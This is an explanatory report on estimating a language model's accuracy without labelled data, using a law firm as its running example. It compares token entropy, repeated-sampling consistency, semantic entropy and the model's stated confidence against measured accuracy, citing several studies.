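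This design needs a correction because a forest that learned nothing would predict the average of the other ten categories, which is lower when the held-out category scores high. Its predictions would have a correlation of −1 with the true scores. Each prediction was therefore measured relative to the average of the categories used for training. As a result, the experiment tests only predictions of how categories score relative to each other, and it gives no MAE on the scale of scores that could be converted into a number of labels.

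| Model | Correlation with judge's scores | AUROC for the four worst categories | Correlation using length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.54 | 0.75 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
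| Ministral 3 3B | −0.22 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The 95% confidence interval excludes zero for the first four models but not for the other five. With only 11 categories, a correlation has to exceed about 0.60 for its interval to exclude zero, so a moderate relation for GPT-OSS or Qwen3 8B remains possible. A high correlation on the benchmarks did not guarantee a high one here. Ministral 3 3B had a correlation of 0.98 in the first experiment and −0.22 in this one. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro do not know what distinguishes the models, but reasoning training is one candidate.

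The judge's scoring prompt is known to favor long responses, so entropy might have worked only because it tracked length. But length alone did much worse than entropy for three of the four successful models, and adding it to the entropy statistics changed none of the four correlations by more than 0.01.

The check does not rule out that the forest identified the type of task. In the four successful models, categories with higher average entropy received higher scores, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.94. On the science and mathematics benchmarks, higher entropy usually went with wrong answers. The reversal may occur because creative requests allow many good wordings, which raises entropy, while small models score lower on requests with a definite right answer. If so, a forest could predict a category's score fairly well without measuring the model's uncertainty about the content. It might also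 miss a decline in scores within one category over time, but the experiment did not test this.

The scores also come from a single model and may be wrong. If the judge gives 9 out of 10 to a fluent memo that cites an overruled case, an estimator trained on its scores will learn to rate such memos highly too. The firm could instead train the estimator on its lawyers' grades of old conversations, but nobody has shown that entropy predicts such grades.

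### Monitoring live traffic

Entropy is convenient for monitoring because the model already computes the token probabilities when it generates a response. Having a second model judge every response costs more as traffic grows. After fitting the classifier once, the firm could average the predicted scores by practice area each week and have lawyers review the areas with the lowest averages.

Changes in temperature, prompt wording or answer format can also shift the entropies, even if the questions stay the same. In tests of Phi-3.5-Mini at four temperatures, the same statistics remained the best at separating right answers from wrong ones, but Memoli Buffa and Del Corro still advise retraining the classifier after any of these changes.

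The firm may not know that the model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a way to detect changes by comparing the probabilities of a response's first token over time. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and it found dozens of unexplained shifts across hundreds of commercial endpoints. The firm could send the same few prompts every day and track the first-token probabilities. If these change, the provider has probably altered the model. If only the entropy of live traffic changes, a change in the questions is the more likely cause.

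A monitor can also use a few labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with many produced by another model. In a simulation where a small question-answering model began to receive prompts it could not answer, using both kinds of labels raised the alarm sooner. More accurate labeling models gave tighter bounds on the error rate. The firm would have to pay lawyers for some labels every week, but it would not have to assume that the relationship between entropy and accuracy stays the same.

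There appears to be no published replication of Entropy Sentinel and no test on a frontier model. Such a test would now be difficult because the leading providers restrict access to token probabilities. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why they had disappeared, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and was told that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return them. Users in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported that the feature stopped working overnight, which would have disabled any monitor that relied on it. According to a 2025 version of Anthropic's documentation, the company's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for token probabilities.

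OpenAI's service has returned log probabilities for some models, but only with reasoning switched off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers quote an error message stating that reasoning models do not support the feature, and they report inconsistent results for GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 without reasoning. According to OpenAI's current guide, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reject requests to switch reasoning off, and the service hides the reasoning tokens. If the old restriction still applies, the firm cannot monitor these models by entropy. It could do so with an open-weight model on its own servers, and it would also control when that model changes.

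## Repeated-sampling experiments: does consistency track accuracy?

A firm that can't see token probabilities can still ask the model each question several times and compare the answers. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to each question at a temperature above zero.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning.
3. Divide the size of the largest group by the number of samples.
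4. Average these shares over the task.

Suppose the firm samples ten answers to each of five questions, and a lawyer then labels them:

| Question | Group sizes | Largest share | Most common answer correct | Share of samples correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | yes | 1.0 |
| 2 | 9, 1 | 0.9 | yes | 0.9 |
| 3 | 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | yes | 0.7 |
| 4 | 5, 3, 2 | 0.5 | no | 0.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.0 | no | 0 |
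| Average | | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The estimate is 82%, but the most common answer is right on only 60% of the questions. Question 5, which the model gets wrong every time, accounts for 20 of the 22 points of error.

The largest share estimates the firm's accuracy when it always uses the most common answer. If the firm instead takes one answer at random, its accuracy averages 58%, and the share of matching pairs estimates it at 72%. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, argue that many uses call for the model's chance of success on each question, because whether a single sampled answer is right is partly luck. Two models with 50% accuracy can differ greatly in these chances. A model with an even chance on every question will produce at least one right answer to 94% of them in four attempts, while a model that always gets half of the questions right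 and the other half wrong will stay at 50% however many attempts it makes.

The share of samples that give the most common answer is also biased upward when there are few samples. If two answers are equally likely, it averages 0.69 with five samples and 0.62 with ten, although each answer has a probability of 0.5. The share of sample pairs that match doesn't have this bias.

### Free text, cost and temperature

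A program can group numbers or option letters by comparing them directly. For free text, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. Their method puts two answers in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other. "Six years from the breach" and "the claim expires six years after the breach" would form one group. An answer adding that the contract can shorten this period would form another, because the first two don't imply the addition. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution of samples across the groups. For the five questions above, it is 0, 0.33, 0.80, 1.03 and 0. The firm would need calibration tasks to convert these values into an accuracy, because they are on a different scale.

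Sampling ten answers to each of the firm's 1,000 questions produces 10,000 answers and 45,000 pairs to compare. This still costs little compared with labeling. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, paid $8.81 in total for ten GPT-4o programs for each of 426 short Python tasks. Long legal answers cost more, but even at $1 each, ten would cost 1% as much as a $1,000 label.

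Temperature affects consistency even when it doesn't change the most common answer. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question with a single token and gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them, which raises "yes" to 0.84. The most common answer is as accurate as before, but the accuracy estimate based on consistency is 14 points higher. In Valentin and colleagues' tests at a temperature of 0.2, GPT-4o's programs disagreed on 54% of the tasks where it made errors. At a temperature of 1, they disagreed on 81%. A correction the firm learns from its calibration tasks therefore applies only at the temperature it used for those tasks.

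### Average consistency compared with accuracy

Most studies of consistency report only how well it ranks single answers. Valentin and colleagues also measured averages over whole benchmarks. They had 16 models write ten programs for each task in MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of Python problems, and ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs per task. They counted how often two programs gave the same output and how often a program's output matched that of a reference solution. Converted to percentages, the results were:

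| | MBPP agreement | MBPP accuracy | Gap | HumanEval agreement | HumanEval accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.1 | 70.4 | 19.7 | 97.1 | 92.4 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 88.8 | 72.3 | 16.5 | 95.2 | 90.7 | 4.4 |
| Ministral 8B | 83.6 | 62.6 | 21.0 | 90.9 | 84.2 | 6.7 |
| Average of 16 models | 88.0 | 69.9 | 18.1 | 94.4 | 89.5 | 4.9 |

If the models' answer probabilities were calibrated, agreement would equal accuracy. Instead, agreement exceeded accuracy by 18 points on MBPP and 5 points on HumanEval. Subtracting HumanEval's average gap from MBPP's agreement gives an accuracy estimate of 83.1% for MBPP, which is still 13 points too high. Assuming that MBPP accuracy equals HumanEval accuracy would give an error of nearly 20 points, so using agreement does help somewhat. But 8 labels would give an estimate about as accurate.

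For the three models in the table, the gap varies much less between models than between benchmarks, so consistency is more useful for comparing models on one task. Valentin and colleagues ranked the 16 models by the share of tasks with any disagreement and again by the share with any error. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. They conclude that a consistency test can reliably replace one that uses reference solutions, which may be true for ranking models but not for measuring their accuracy. Even the ranking can be wrong when models are close. On MBPP, Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs agreed more often than GPT-4o's but were less accurate.

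Disagreement set only a loose upper limit on accuracy here. The 12% disagreement on MBPP implies an accuracy of at most 94%, but the actual accuracy was 70%. The limit might not hold at all for the firm, since two legal memos can reach different conclusions and both be acceptable.

Consistency was also too high in a smaller study of questions with short answers. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic 130 prompts each and sampled five answers per prompt. The last two rows below are calculated from the accuracies they report at different entropy cutoffs.

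| Size of the largest group | Cases | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 421 | 90% |
| 4 of 5 | about 69 | about 46% |
| 3 of 5 or fewer | about 30 | about 20% |

Unanimous answers were more likely to be correct, but when a single answer dissented, the majority was wrong about half the time. The most common answer made up about 95% of samples on average, while accuracy was 80.6%, so using that share to estimate accuracy would have given a figure 14 points too high. The AUROC was 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.68 on mathematics problems. It was 0.96 on instructions such as writing a sentence without digits, but there the program grouped answers by whether they passed the same check that graded them, and the firm has no such check.

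The gap between consistency and accuracy is sometimes smaller. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and had models answer each one 100 times at temperature 1. For every model tested, answers that came up more often were more likely to be right. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the frequency of the most common answer roughly equaled its accuracy.

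### Changing the question instead of the random seed

Repeated samples from one prompt share any bias that the prompt causes. If a model always picks the first of four options, its ten answers to the same prompt will all agree. If the prompts rotate which option comes first, the model will pick each of the four in turn, and the most common answer will make up only about a quarter of the ten.

An early proposal of this kind used altered text instead of questions. In *Bring Your Own Data! Self-Supervised Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Jain, Saifullah and colleagues (2023) inserted "not" after the first "is", "was" or "were" in 1,000 Wikipedia sentences and measured how much this raised the logarithm of the model's perplexity. A model that has learned that April is the fourth month should assign higher perplexity to "April is not the fourth month of the year" than to the original sentence.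 Across models, the average increase closely tracked accuracy on TriviaQA.

One exception was a model from Cohere, whose sensitivity was low relative to its accuracy. When Jain and colleagues negated the trivia questions, it rarely changed its answers. Asked what type of creature a sterlet is, it answered "Fish", and it gave the same answer when asked what type of creature a sterlet is not. The method also requires text that is mostly true. Jain and colleagues suggest that legal textbooks would be suitable and fan fiction less so. The firm could use its treatises to compare models, but it could not determine from the score alone what share of the firm's questions a model gets right.

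*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compared three ways of testing consistency on actual questions. The first repeats the same prompt, the second paraphrases it, and the third, called cross-contextual consistency (C3), puts a neutral sentence on the same topic before the question. For example, "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" precedes a question about which EP a singer released in 2019. C3 is high when the distribution of 30 answers to the original prompts is similar to that of 30 answers to the altered ones.

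They report expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups with similar scores and averages the gap between score and accuracy over the groups. The gap for a whole task can't be larger than this, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. These are the averages over 16 models, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Same prompt | Paraphrases | Added context (C3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 39.3 | 41.1 | 16.6 |
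| High-school statistics (MMLU) | 38.2 | 40.6 | 33.8 |
| Long factual texts (FActScore) | 22.5 | 24.9 | 16.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 22.4 | 27.1 | 18.9 |
| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 14.2 | 15.7 | 7.2 |
| HumanEval | 13.1 | 16.5 | 11.0 |

Paraphrasing was slightly worse than repeating the prompt on every benchmark, which Wu, Jiang and Aragam attribute partly to paraphrases that change the meaning of a question. Adding context was better than repeating the prompt on all six benchmarks, although the large improvement on SimpleQA probably comes mostly from lower scores overall. The models got most SimpleQA questions wrong, so lower scores are closer to accuracy even if they don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better. C3's AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.82, compared with 0.79 for repeating the prompt and 0.49 for the models' stated confidence.

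As defined, C3 is also close to 1 for a model that guesses at random among four options both with and without the added sentence, because the two distributions are the same. The firm would therefore need to check how much the answers to each prompt vary, as well as how much they change between prompts.

Other variants ask about the same knowledge in a different way. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) measures how often an answer given in one language also appears in others. In *Explain-Query-Test*, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025) had models explain a topic, write multiple-choice questions based on the explanation, and later answer the questions without seeing the explanation. Accuracy on these questions correlated at 0.36 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, accounting for only about 13% of the variation.

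They also paraphrased each question three times and scored how consistently the models chose the same option, with 1 meaning the choice never changed. Averaged over five models, the score was 0.93 in law and 0.91 in biology, although the models were less accurate in law than in biology on MMLU-Pro. A firm that used this score to compare practice areas could easily trust the models in the wrong ones.

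More consistent models can make more mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then to judge whether their output had that property. They compared each model's consistency on medical concepts with how often it reproduced mistakes that physicians had confirmed. After adjusting for scores on a medical exam, a 0.1 increase in consistency (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake. This association held only between models, since a single model's consistency on a concept did not predict its mistakes about that concept.

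This kind of consistency differs from agreement between repeated answers, and ten models is a small sample. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads would also pass many of these tests. Mancoridis and Hitzig say that more work is needed to separate that tendency from consistency.

The variants also show why it is hard to infer what a model believes from how consistent it is. Repeated sampling measures how much the answers vary for one prompt at one temperature. If a model gives the same answer ten times but a different one after a neutral sentence is added, neither result shows which answer it believes. The Cohere model's answers about the sterlet were perfectly consistent, but they seem to reflect an association between two words more than an understanding of the question. Variation is ambiguous too, since a model may know several acceptable answers and choose among them at random.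 The firm can predict accuracy without settling what the model believes, but it needs to know how often consistent answers are wrong.

### Errors that the model repeats every time

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies errors that repeated sampling cannot reveal. It calls an error self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all have the same meaning as the model's wrong answer at temperature zero. Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

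The effect on an accuracy estimate is simple to calculate. Let r be the share of questions on which the model repeats a wrong answer every time. On the remaining questions, suppose the average largest share and the accuracy are both s. Then

estimate = r + (1 − r)s,

accuracy = (1 − r)s.

The estimate is too high by exactly r. If r is 10% and s is 80%, the estimate is 82% and the accuracy is 72%. More samples won't reduce this error. Subtracting the r measured on the calibration tasks removes it only if r is the same on the new questions.

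The estimate's bias doesn't necessarily shrink as models improve. Suppose a larger model reduces inconsistent errors from 30% of questions to 5%, while repeated errors remain at 10%. Accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, but the estimate is still 10 points too high. Repeated errors also make up a larger share of all errors, rising from a quarter to two thirds.

How often a model appears to repeat the same wrong answer depends on the number of samples. In Arana and colleagues' study, the model gave the same wrong answer all five times in 40 of 520 cases (7.7%), which accounts for about half of the 14-point gap between consistency and accuracy. Some of these answers would probably have varied with more samples, since an answer with a probability of 0.8 appears in all of five samples 33% of the time but in all of fifteen only 4% of the time. However, more samples don't expose every error. When Valentin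 and colleagues increased the number of GPT-4o's programs from 10 to 50 per task, the share of MBPP tasks with faulty programs where any disagreement appeared rose from 72% to 81%. On the other 19%, all the programs behaved alike on the inputs tested. Valentin and colleagues note that task descriptions can be ambiguous and reference solutions wrong, so some of these cases may not be model errors.

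Semantic entropy does not help find these errors. Across four models and two datasets, Tan and colleagues found that its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers were inconsistent, but 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary, while self-consistent wrong answers hardly ever do.

Varying the context may expose some repeated errors, as C3's results on SimpleQA suggest. But Wu, Jiang and Aragam also found questions that the models kept answering incorrectly no matter which sentence came first, including a cluster of the statistics questions.

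A second model offers a more independent check. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. If the firm's model repeats errors on 10% of questions and a second model consistently shares 9.6% of those errors, the two would consistently agree on a wrong answer to about 1% of all questions. Other pairs may share more errors, and when two models disagree, the firm still doesn't know which is right.

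Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to the second model and trained a small classifier on the second model's internal states to predict whether the answer was correct. They combined this with a similar classifier for the first model. For self-consistent errors on a dataset not used in training, the first model's classifier alone had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.79, and the combination had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.88.

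The second model's classifier can also work alone. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, a classifier based on Llama-3.1-70B had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for one based on Qwen's own states. The firm could therefore run an open model on its own servers to check a commercial model's answers. It would need labeled answers from old matters to train the classifier. Tan and colleagues also did not test whether averaging the classifier's predictions gives an accurate estimate for a whole task.

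## Elicitation experiments: asking the model how well it will do

The law firm can also simply ask the model how likely it is to be right. This needs no token probabilities or repeated samples, and any chat service will return a number. Researchers call such a number verbalized confidence. Its meaning depends on what the model has seen when it replies, and the firm could ask at four different points:

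| When the firm asks | Example | Prompts for 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| After each answer | How likely is it that the answer you just gave is correct? | 1,000 |
| Before each answer | How likely are you to answer this question correctly? | 1,000 |
| With a set of questions shown | What share of these 50 questions would you answer correctly? | 20 |
| With only a description | What share of research questions on U.S. family law would you answer correctly? | 1 |

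Asking a model about each of its answers gives one confidence per question, and these have to be averaged to forecast its accuracy on the task. Asking about a set of questions or a task description gives that forecast directly. A model that has already answered can check its reasoning for mistakes, but one given only a description must rely on general knowledge of the subject and of language models.

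### From stated confidences to a task forecast

As with token probabilities, the average of 1,000 stated confidences equals the model's accuracy if the overstatements and understatements cancel out. Stated confidences have the added problem that a model may use only a few distinct values.

Rounding alone does little harm to the accuracy estimate. If a model rounds to the nearest 10 points, no confidence moves by more than 5, and the upward and downward errors largely cancel. Using only the top of the scale does more harm. Suppose 700 of the firm's answers each have a 90% chance of being correct and the other 300 have a 40% chance, but the model never states less than 80%. If it states 90% for the first group and 80% for the second, its average stated confidence is 87%, while the expected accuracy is 75%.

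Matta and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested a Qwen reasoning model on short factual questions. Its stated confidences bunched near certainty and had an AUROC of only 0.56, compared with 0.83 for the share of its 16 sampled answers that matched. The researchers also added up the confidences it stated for its different answers to the same question, which should total 1 because only one answer can be correct. The total differed from 1 by 5.1 on average, so the model must often have expressed near-certainty in several incompatible answers.

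Bunching also interferes with average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs a threshold where the share of calibration answers above it equals the share that are correct. Suppose a model states 99% for 350 of 1,000 calibration answers, 95% for 500 and 80% for 150, and 700 of the answers are correct. No threshold can put more than 350 but fewer than 850 answers above it. The closest estimate is therefore 85%, which is 15 points too high even on the questions used to set the threshold.

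### Before, during and after a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measured the bias in models' stated confidence on programming tasks. In their first experiment, they asked models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic for the probability of solving each of the 1,140 Python problems in BigCodeBench, and had them attempt each problem in a separate prompt. Every model's average stated probability was higher than the share of problems it solved. The standard error of that share is at most about 1.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain why every model was overconfident.

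Overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose among the Claude models, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most models did better than chance at giving higher probabilities to problems they could solve than to those they couldn't. Again, this ability improved with capability only among the Claude models.

Barkan and colleagues had to switch off hidden reasoning in this experiment because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the whole problem before stating its confidence. The firm would face the same ambiguity with a current reasoning model, which may attempt the problem in its hidden reasoning even when asked to state its confidence before answering.

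Another of their experiments avoided this problem by using tasks too long to solve in hidden reasoning. These were 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, in which a model must resolve a reported issue in a real software project. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a test, and after every call it stated the probability that it would eventually succeed. The researchers expected these predictions to improve as the model gained information about the task. They tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic, counting different reasoning settings separately.

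Most models' confidence estimates did not improve as the models worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Confidence stated after submission separated successes from failures significantly better than confidence stated after the first step for only four of the ten models. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

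The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved the AUROC. Their confidence on tasks they went on to fail rose more slowly but kept rising, and the AUROC later fell below its starting value. Several Sonnet models' AUROC then improved markedly when they were asked to reflect on their submitted work, although a higher AUROC does not imply less overconfidence.

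Barkan and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before. If the firm uses its old matters to measure the bias in confidences the model states before answering, it can't use that figure to correct confidences stated after answering.

### Forecasts for a whole subject

Asking for a single forecast takes much less compute, but the model may then describe language models in general rather than itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this on nine kinds of behavior in *Strangers to Themselves*. The closest to the firm's problem is accuracy on MMLU subjects. They measured each model's accuracy on 20 questions per subject, used 34 subjects to choose the prompts, and tested the predictions on the other 23. The twelve models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. The table shows the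 average correlation between predicted and measured accuracy across the test subjects.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Description of the subject; the model forecasts its own accuracy | 0.06 |
| Description; the model forecasts for capable AI agents in general | 0.10 |
| Descriptions of two subjects; the model picks one | 0.29 |
| The model's own accuracy on other subjects, shown to it as examples | 0.10 |
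| The exact questions; the model forecasts its own accuracy | 0.43 |
| The exact questions; the model forecasts for AI agents in general | 0.40 |
| The exact questions; average of other models' forecasts about themselves | 0.62 |
| Average of other models' measured accuracy | 0.83 |

The models' forecasts were almost unrelated to their accuracy when they were given only a description. Showing them the questions improved the forecasts considerably. In that version the models forecast a rate for each question, so it resembles averaging confidences stated before answering.

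The forecasts for "capable AI agents in general" are a control. They use the same questions and information as the self-forecasts and differ only in whom they are about. If a model had information about its own strengths that didn't apply to other models, its self-forecasts should have been clearly better, but they were better by only 0.03. The self-forecasts also matched the models' own accuracy only 0.03 better than they matched the accuracy of other models.

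There was, however, very little for a model to know about itself in this test. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation between subjects was specific to one model. With 20 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 10 points, so even a perfect forecast could not correlate perfectly with the measurements. Let c be the highest correlation this noise allows, and r the correlation between a model's accuracy and the average accuracy of the others. The share specific to the model is then

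1 − (r/c)².

For MMLU accuracy, the share was about 4%, so r was about 98% of c. The same subjects were hard for nearly all the models. The estimate depends on which models are compared. It is an upper limit on what a model could report about itself, since the model may be unable to report some of its peculiarities.

Forecasts based on which subjects are hard for language models in general would have correlated far better with the results, so the correlation of 0.06 is not mainly a failure of self-knowledge. The results also don't rule out self-knowledge on tasks where models differ more. On other behaviors in the study, such as following an airline's booking policy, much more of the variation was specific to individual models, but self-forecasts still had no clear advantage over general ones.

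Other models' measured accuracy was the best predictor, but computing it requires an answer key for the target questions. Without one, the firm could show its questions to several other models, ask each how well it would do, and average the forecasts. Part of the improvement from 0.43 to 0.62 probably comes from averaging out the noise in single forecasts. If the firm wants to ask about only one model, asking about AI agents in general may work better, because naming the model itself raised the predicted accuracy without improving the correlation much.

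As with the entropy-based estimates, a high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted percentages are accurate. One check is whether they beat a constant forecast. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models for their chance of answering a question correctly, as one of nine tests of how well models predict their own behavior. By default, the prompt contained the correct answer, which the firm could not supply. Even so, Claude Opus 4.7 once estimated a 60% chance of giving the answer it had been shown, but gave a different one in all five samples.

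When Zeng and colleagues hid the correct answer from six frontier models, the mean squared error of the forecasts was 0.24, counting unreadable replies as complete misses. Always forecasting a model's overall accuracy p gives an error of at most p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for a model that is right 80% of the time. The forecasts could therefore have beaten a constant one only if the models' average accuracy was between about 40% and 60%. The firm doesn't know p, but a forecast that does worse than a constant gives little information about which questions are harder.

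They also found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own behavior. After they trained a Llama model and a Qwen model to predict how often editing a prompt would change an answer, the Qwen model predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did. In another pair of models, each had an advantage in predicting itself.

### Statements compared with the spread of predictions

Ren and colleagues compared self-ratings with other signals that need no labels. Their models predicted a yes/no outcome, such as whether a person has diabetes, for each row of a data table. The researchers scored the predictions on each of 31 tasks by AUC, the chance that a row with the outcome receives a higher predicted probability than a row without it.

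For the self-ratings, each model read only a description of the task, then either predicted its own AUC or rated its confidence on a scale of 1 to 5 or 0 to 1. GPT-4o's ratings were related to its performance, but those of GPT-4o-mini and two smaller open models were not. Averaging the confidence that a model stated for individual rows also predicted performance well for GPT-4o and poorly for the others.

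The standard deviation of the predicted probabilities was the best predictor of AUC for all four models, accounting for 61% of the variation for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model that assigns every patient a probability near 0.55 has probably found nothing in the data that distinguishes them, regardless of its own estimate of its skill. Over a larger set of 316 tasks, GPT-4o-mini's average AUC was 0.72 overall and 0.84 on tasks where the standard deviation was at least 0.4.

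The spread of predictions would be more useful to the firm for screening out unsuitable tasks than for estimating accuracy, because AUC ignores the level of the probabilities. A model that gives 0.6 to every healthy patient and 0.9 to every ill one has a perfect AUC, but with a cutoff of 0.5 it predicts illness for everyone and is wrong about all the healthy patients. The models' probabilities were often too high or too low throughout a task.

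### Asking about effort

It may also be better to ask the model about something other than confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models answer questions from 38 tasks, ranging from word puzzles to difficult science exams. The models then rated each answer from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, the effort the question took, their ability to do it, and how pleasant it was.

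Effort and ability usually predicted errors better than confidence. With the best scale for each model, the average AUROC was 7 to 10 points higher than with confidence alone, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. This somewhat overstates the gain, because choosing the best scale required labels. Effort worked best on tasks that needed multi-step reasoning, while confidence and ability more often worked best on those that mainly required recalling facts. A firm might therefore ask about ability for a question about the length of a limitation period, and about effort for a question about how three statutes interact.

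Effort ratings were also closer to accuracy on average after the researchers put both on a common scale. Confidence and ability ratings were almost always too optimistic, while effort ratings were sometimes too pessimistic. But an effort rating of 4 out of 10 doesn't predict any particular share of correct answers, so this result may depend partly on how the researchers converted the ratings. They note that pleasantness ratings had a small calibration error only because they stayed close to the average. That can't fully explain the result for effort, because effort ratings were also the best of the seven at separating right answers from wrong ones.

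The model's average ratings were more optimistic on tasks where its accuracy was higher. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the model could be using knowledge of its own abilities or general knowledge of which questions are easy. Either kind of knowledge would be enough for the firm's purpose.

### Does better calibration give a better ranking of tasks?

If a model's confidences were perfectly calibrated within every practice area, their averages would equal the accuracies, and the areas would automatically be in the right order. Anything short of that guarantees much less. Suppose two models have the same accuracies in three practice areas but state different confidences:

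| Practice area | Accuracy of both models | Average confidence, model X | Average confidence, model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 70% | 95% | 64% |
| Tax | 60% | 93% | 66% |
| Litigation | 50% | 91% | 52% |

Model X's confidence is off by 33 points on average but ranks the areas correctly. Model Y's is off by less than 5 points but wrongly ranks tax above contracts. For the firm, model Y's confidence is much better for estimating how many answers are correct, while model X's is better for deciding which area needs the most review.

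Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, found a similar reversal among small models on seven multiple-choice tasks. They calculated confidence from the probabilities of the answer options, not from the models' statements, but made the same comparison between single answers and whole tasks. The table also shows how far off an estimate from a few labeled questions would be.

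| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for single answers | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Calibration error for single answers (points) | 33.1 | 23.8 | 6.9 |
| Average gap between a task's mean confidence and accuracy (points) | 32.8 | 23.5 | 5.9 |
| Rank correlation across tasks | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Average error with 4 labels (points) | 17.6 | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| Average error with 16 labels (points) | 8.9 | 7.9 | 7.1 |

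Qwen3-4B's confidence was better than Qwen3-1.7B's on both single-answer measures but ranked the tasks slightly worse. With only seven tasks, swapping two neighboring tasks in the predicted order would be enough to produce this difference, if their true ranks are two places apart. The newest model was best on every measure of confidence. These results show that better calibration doesn't guarantee a better ranking, but they don't show that the two usually conflict.

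Calibration mattered a great deal for estimating accuracy itself. Mean confidence was less accurate than an estimate from four labels for both Qwen3 models, but more accurate than one from 16 labels for Qwen3.5-4B. At the firm's cost of $1,000 per label, using mean confidence would save less than $4,000 per task with either Qwen3 model and more than $16,000 with Qwen3.5-4B.

### Correcting the bias with old labels

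Stated confidence is useful because it remains available when a provider hides token probabilities. If the model's overconfidence were constant, the firm could remove it with the difference-of-confidences method described earlier. None of the studies in this section tested this correction, but several give evidence on whether the overconfidence is constant.

The bias appears to change with task difficulty. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in larger models on standard tasks but remained large on hard ones. The correction a large model needs on hard tasks would therefore be too big for standard tasks. The preregistered study of calibration described earlier also found more overconfidence on harder tasks. In the earlier example, subtracting a 20-point bias gave an estimate of 65% for the new questions. If those questions were harder and the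 model scored 45%, the estimate would be 20 points too high.

Showing a model its past accuracy may not be enough for it to predict its accuracy on new tasks. In Blandfort and Pawar's test on MMLU, models saw their own accuracy on some subjects and forecast their accuracy on others. These forecasts correlated with actual accuracy at only 0.10. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.19.

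A different problem arises when the model's stated confidences are nearly all close to 100%. If they average 98% on both the old matters and the new ones, subtracting the old bias from the new average gives the old accuracy. The firm would have paid for 1,000 extra prompts and got the same estimate as if it had assumed that accuracy hadn't changed.

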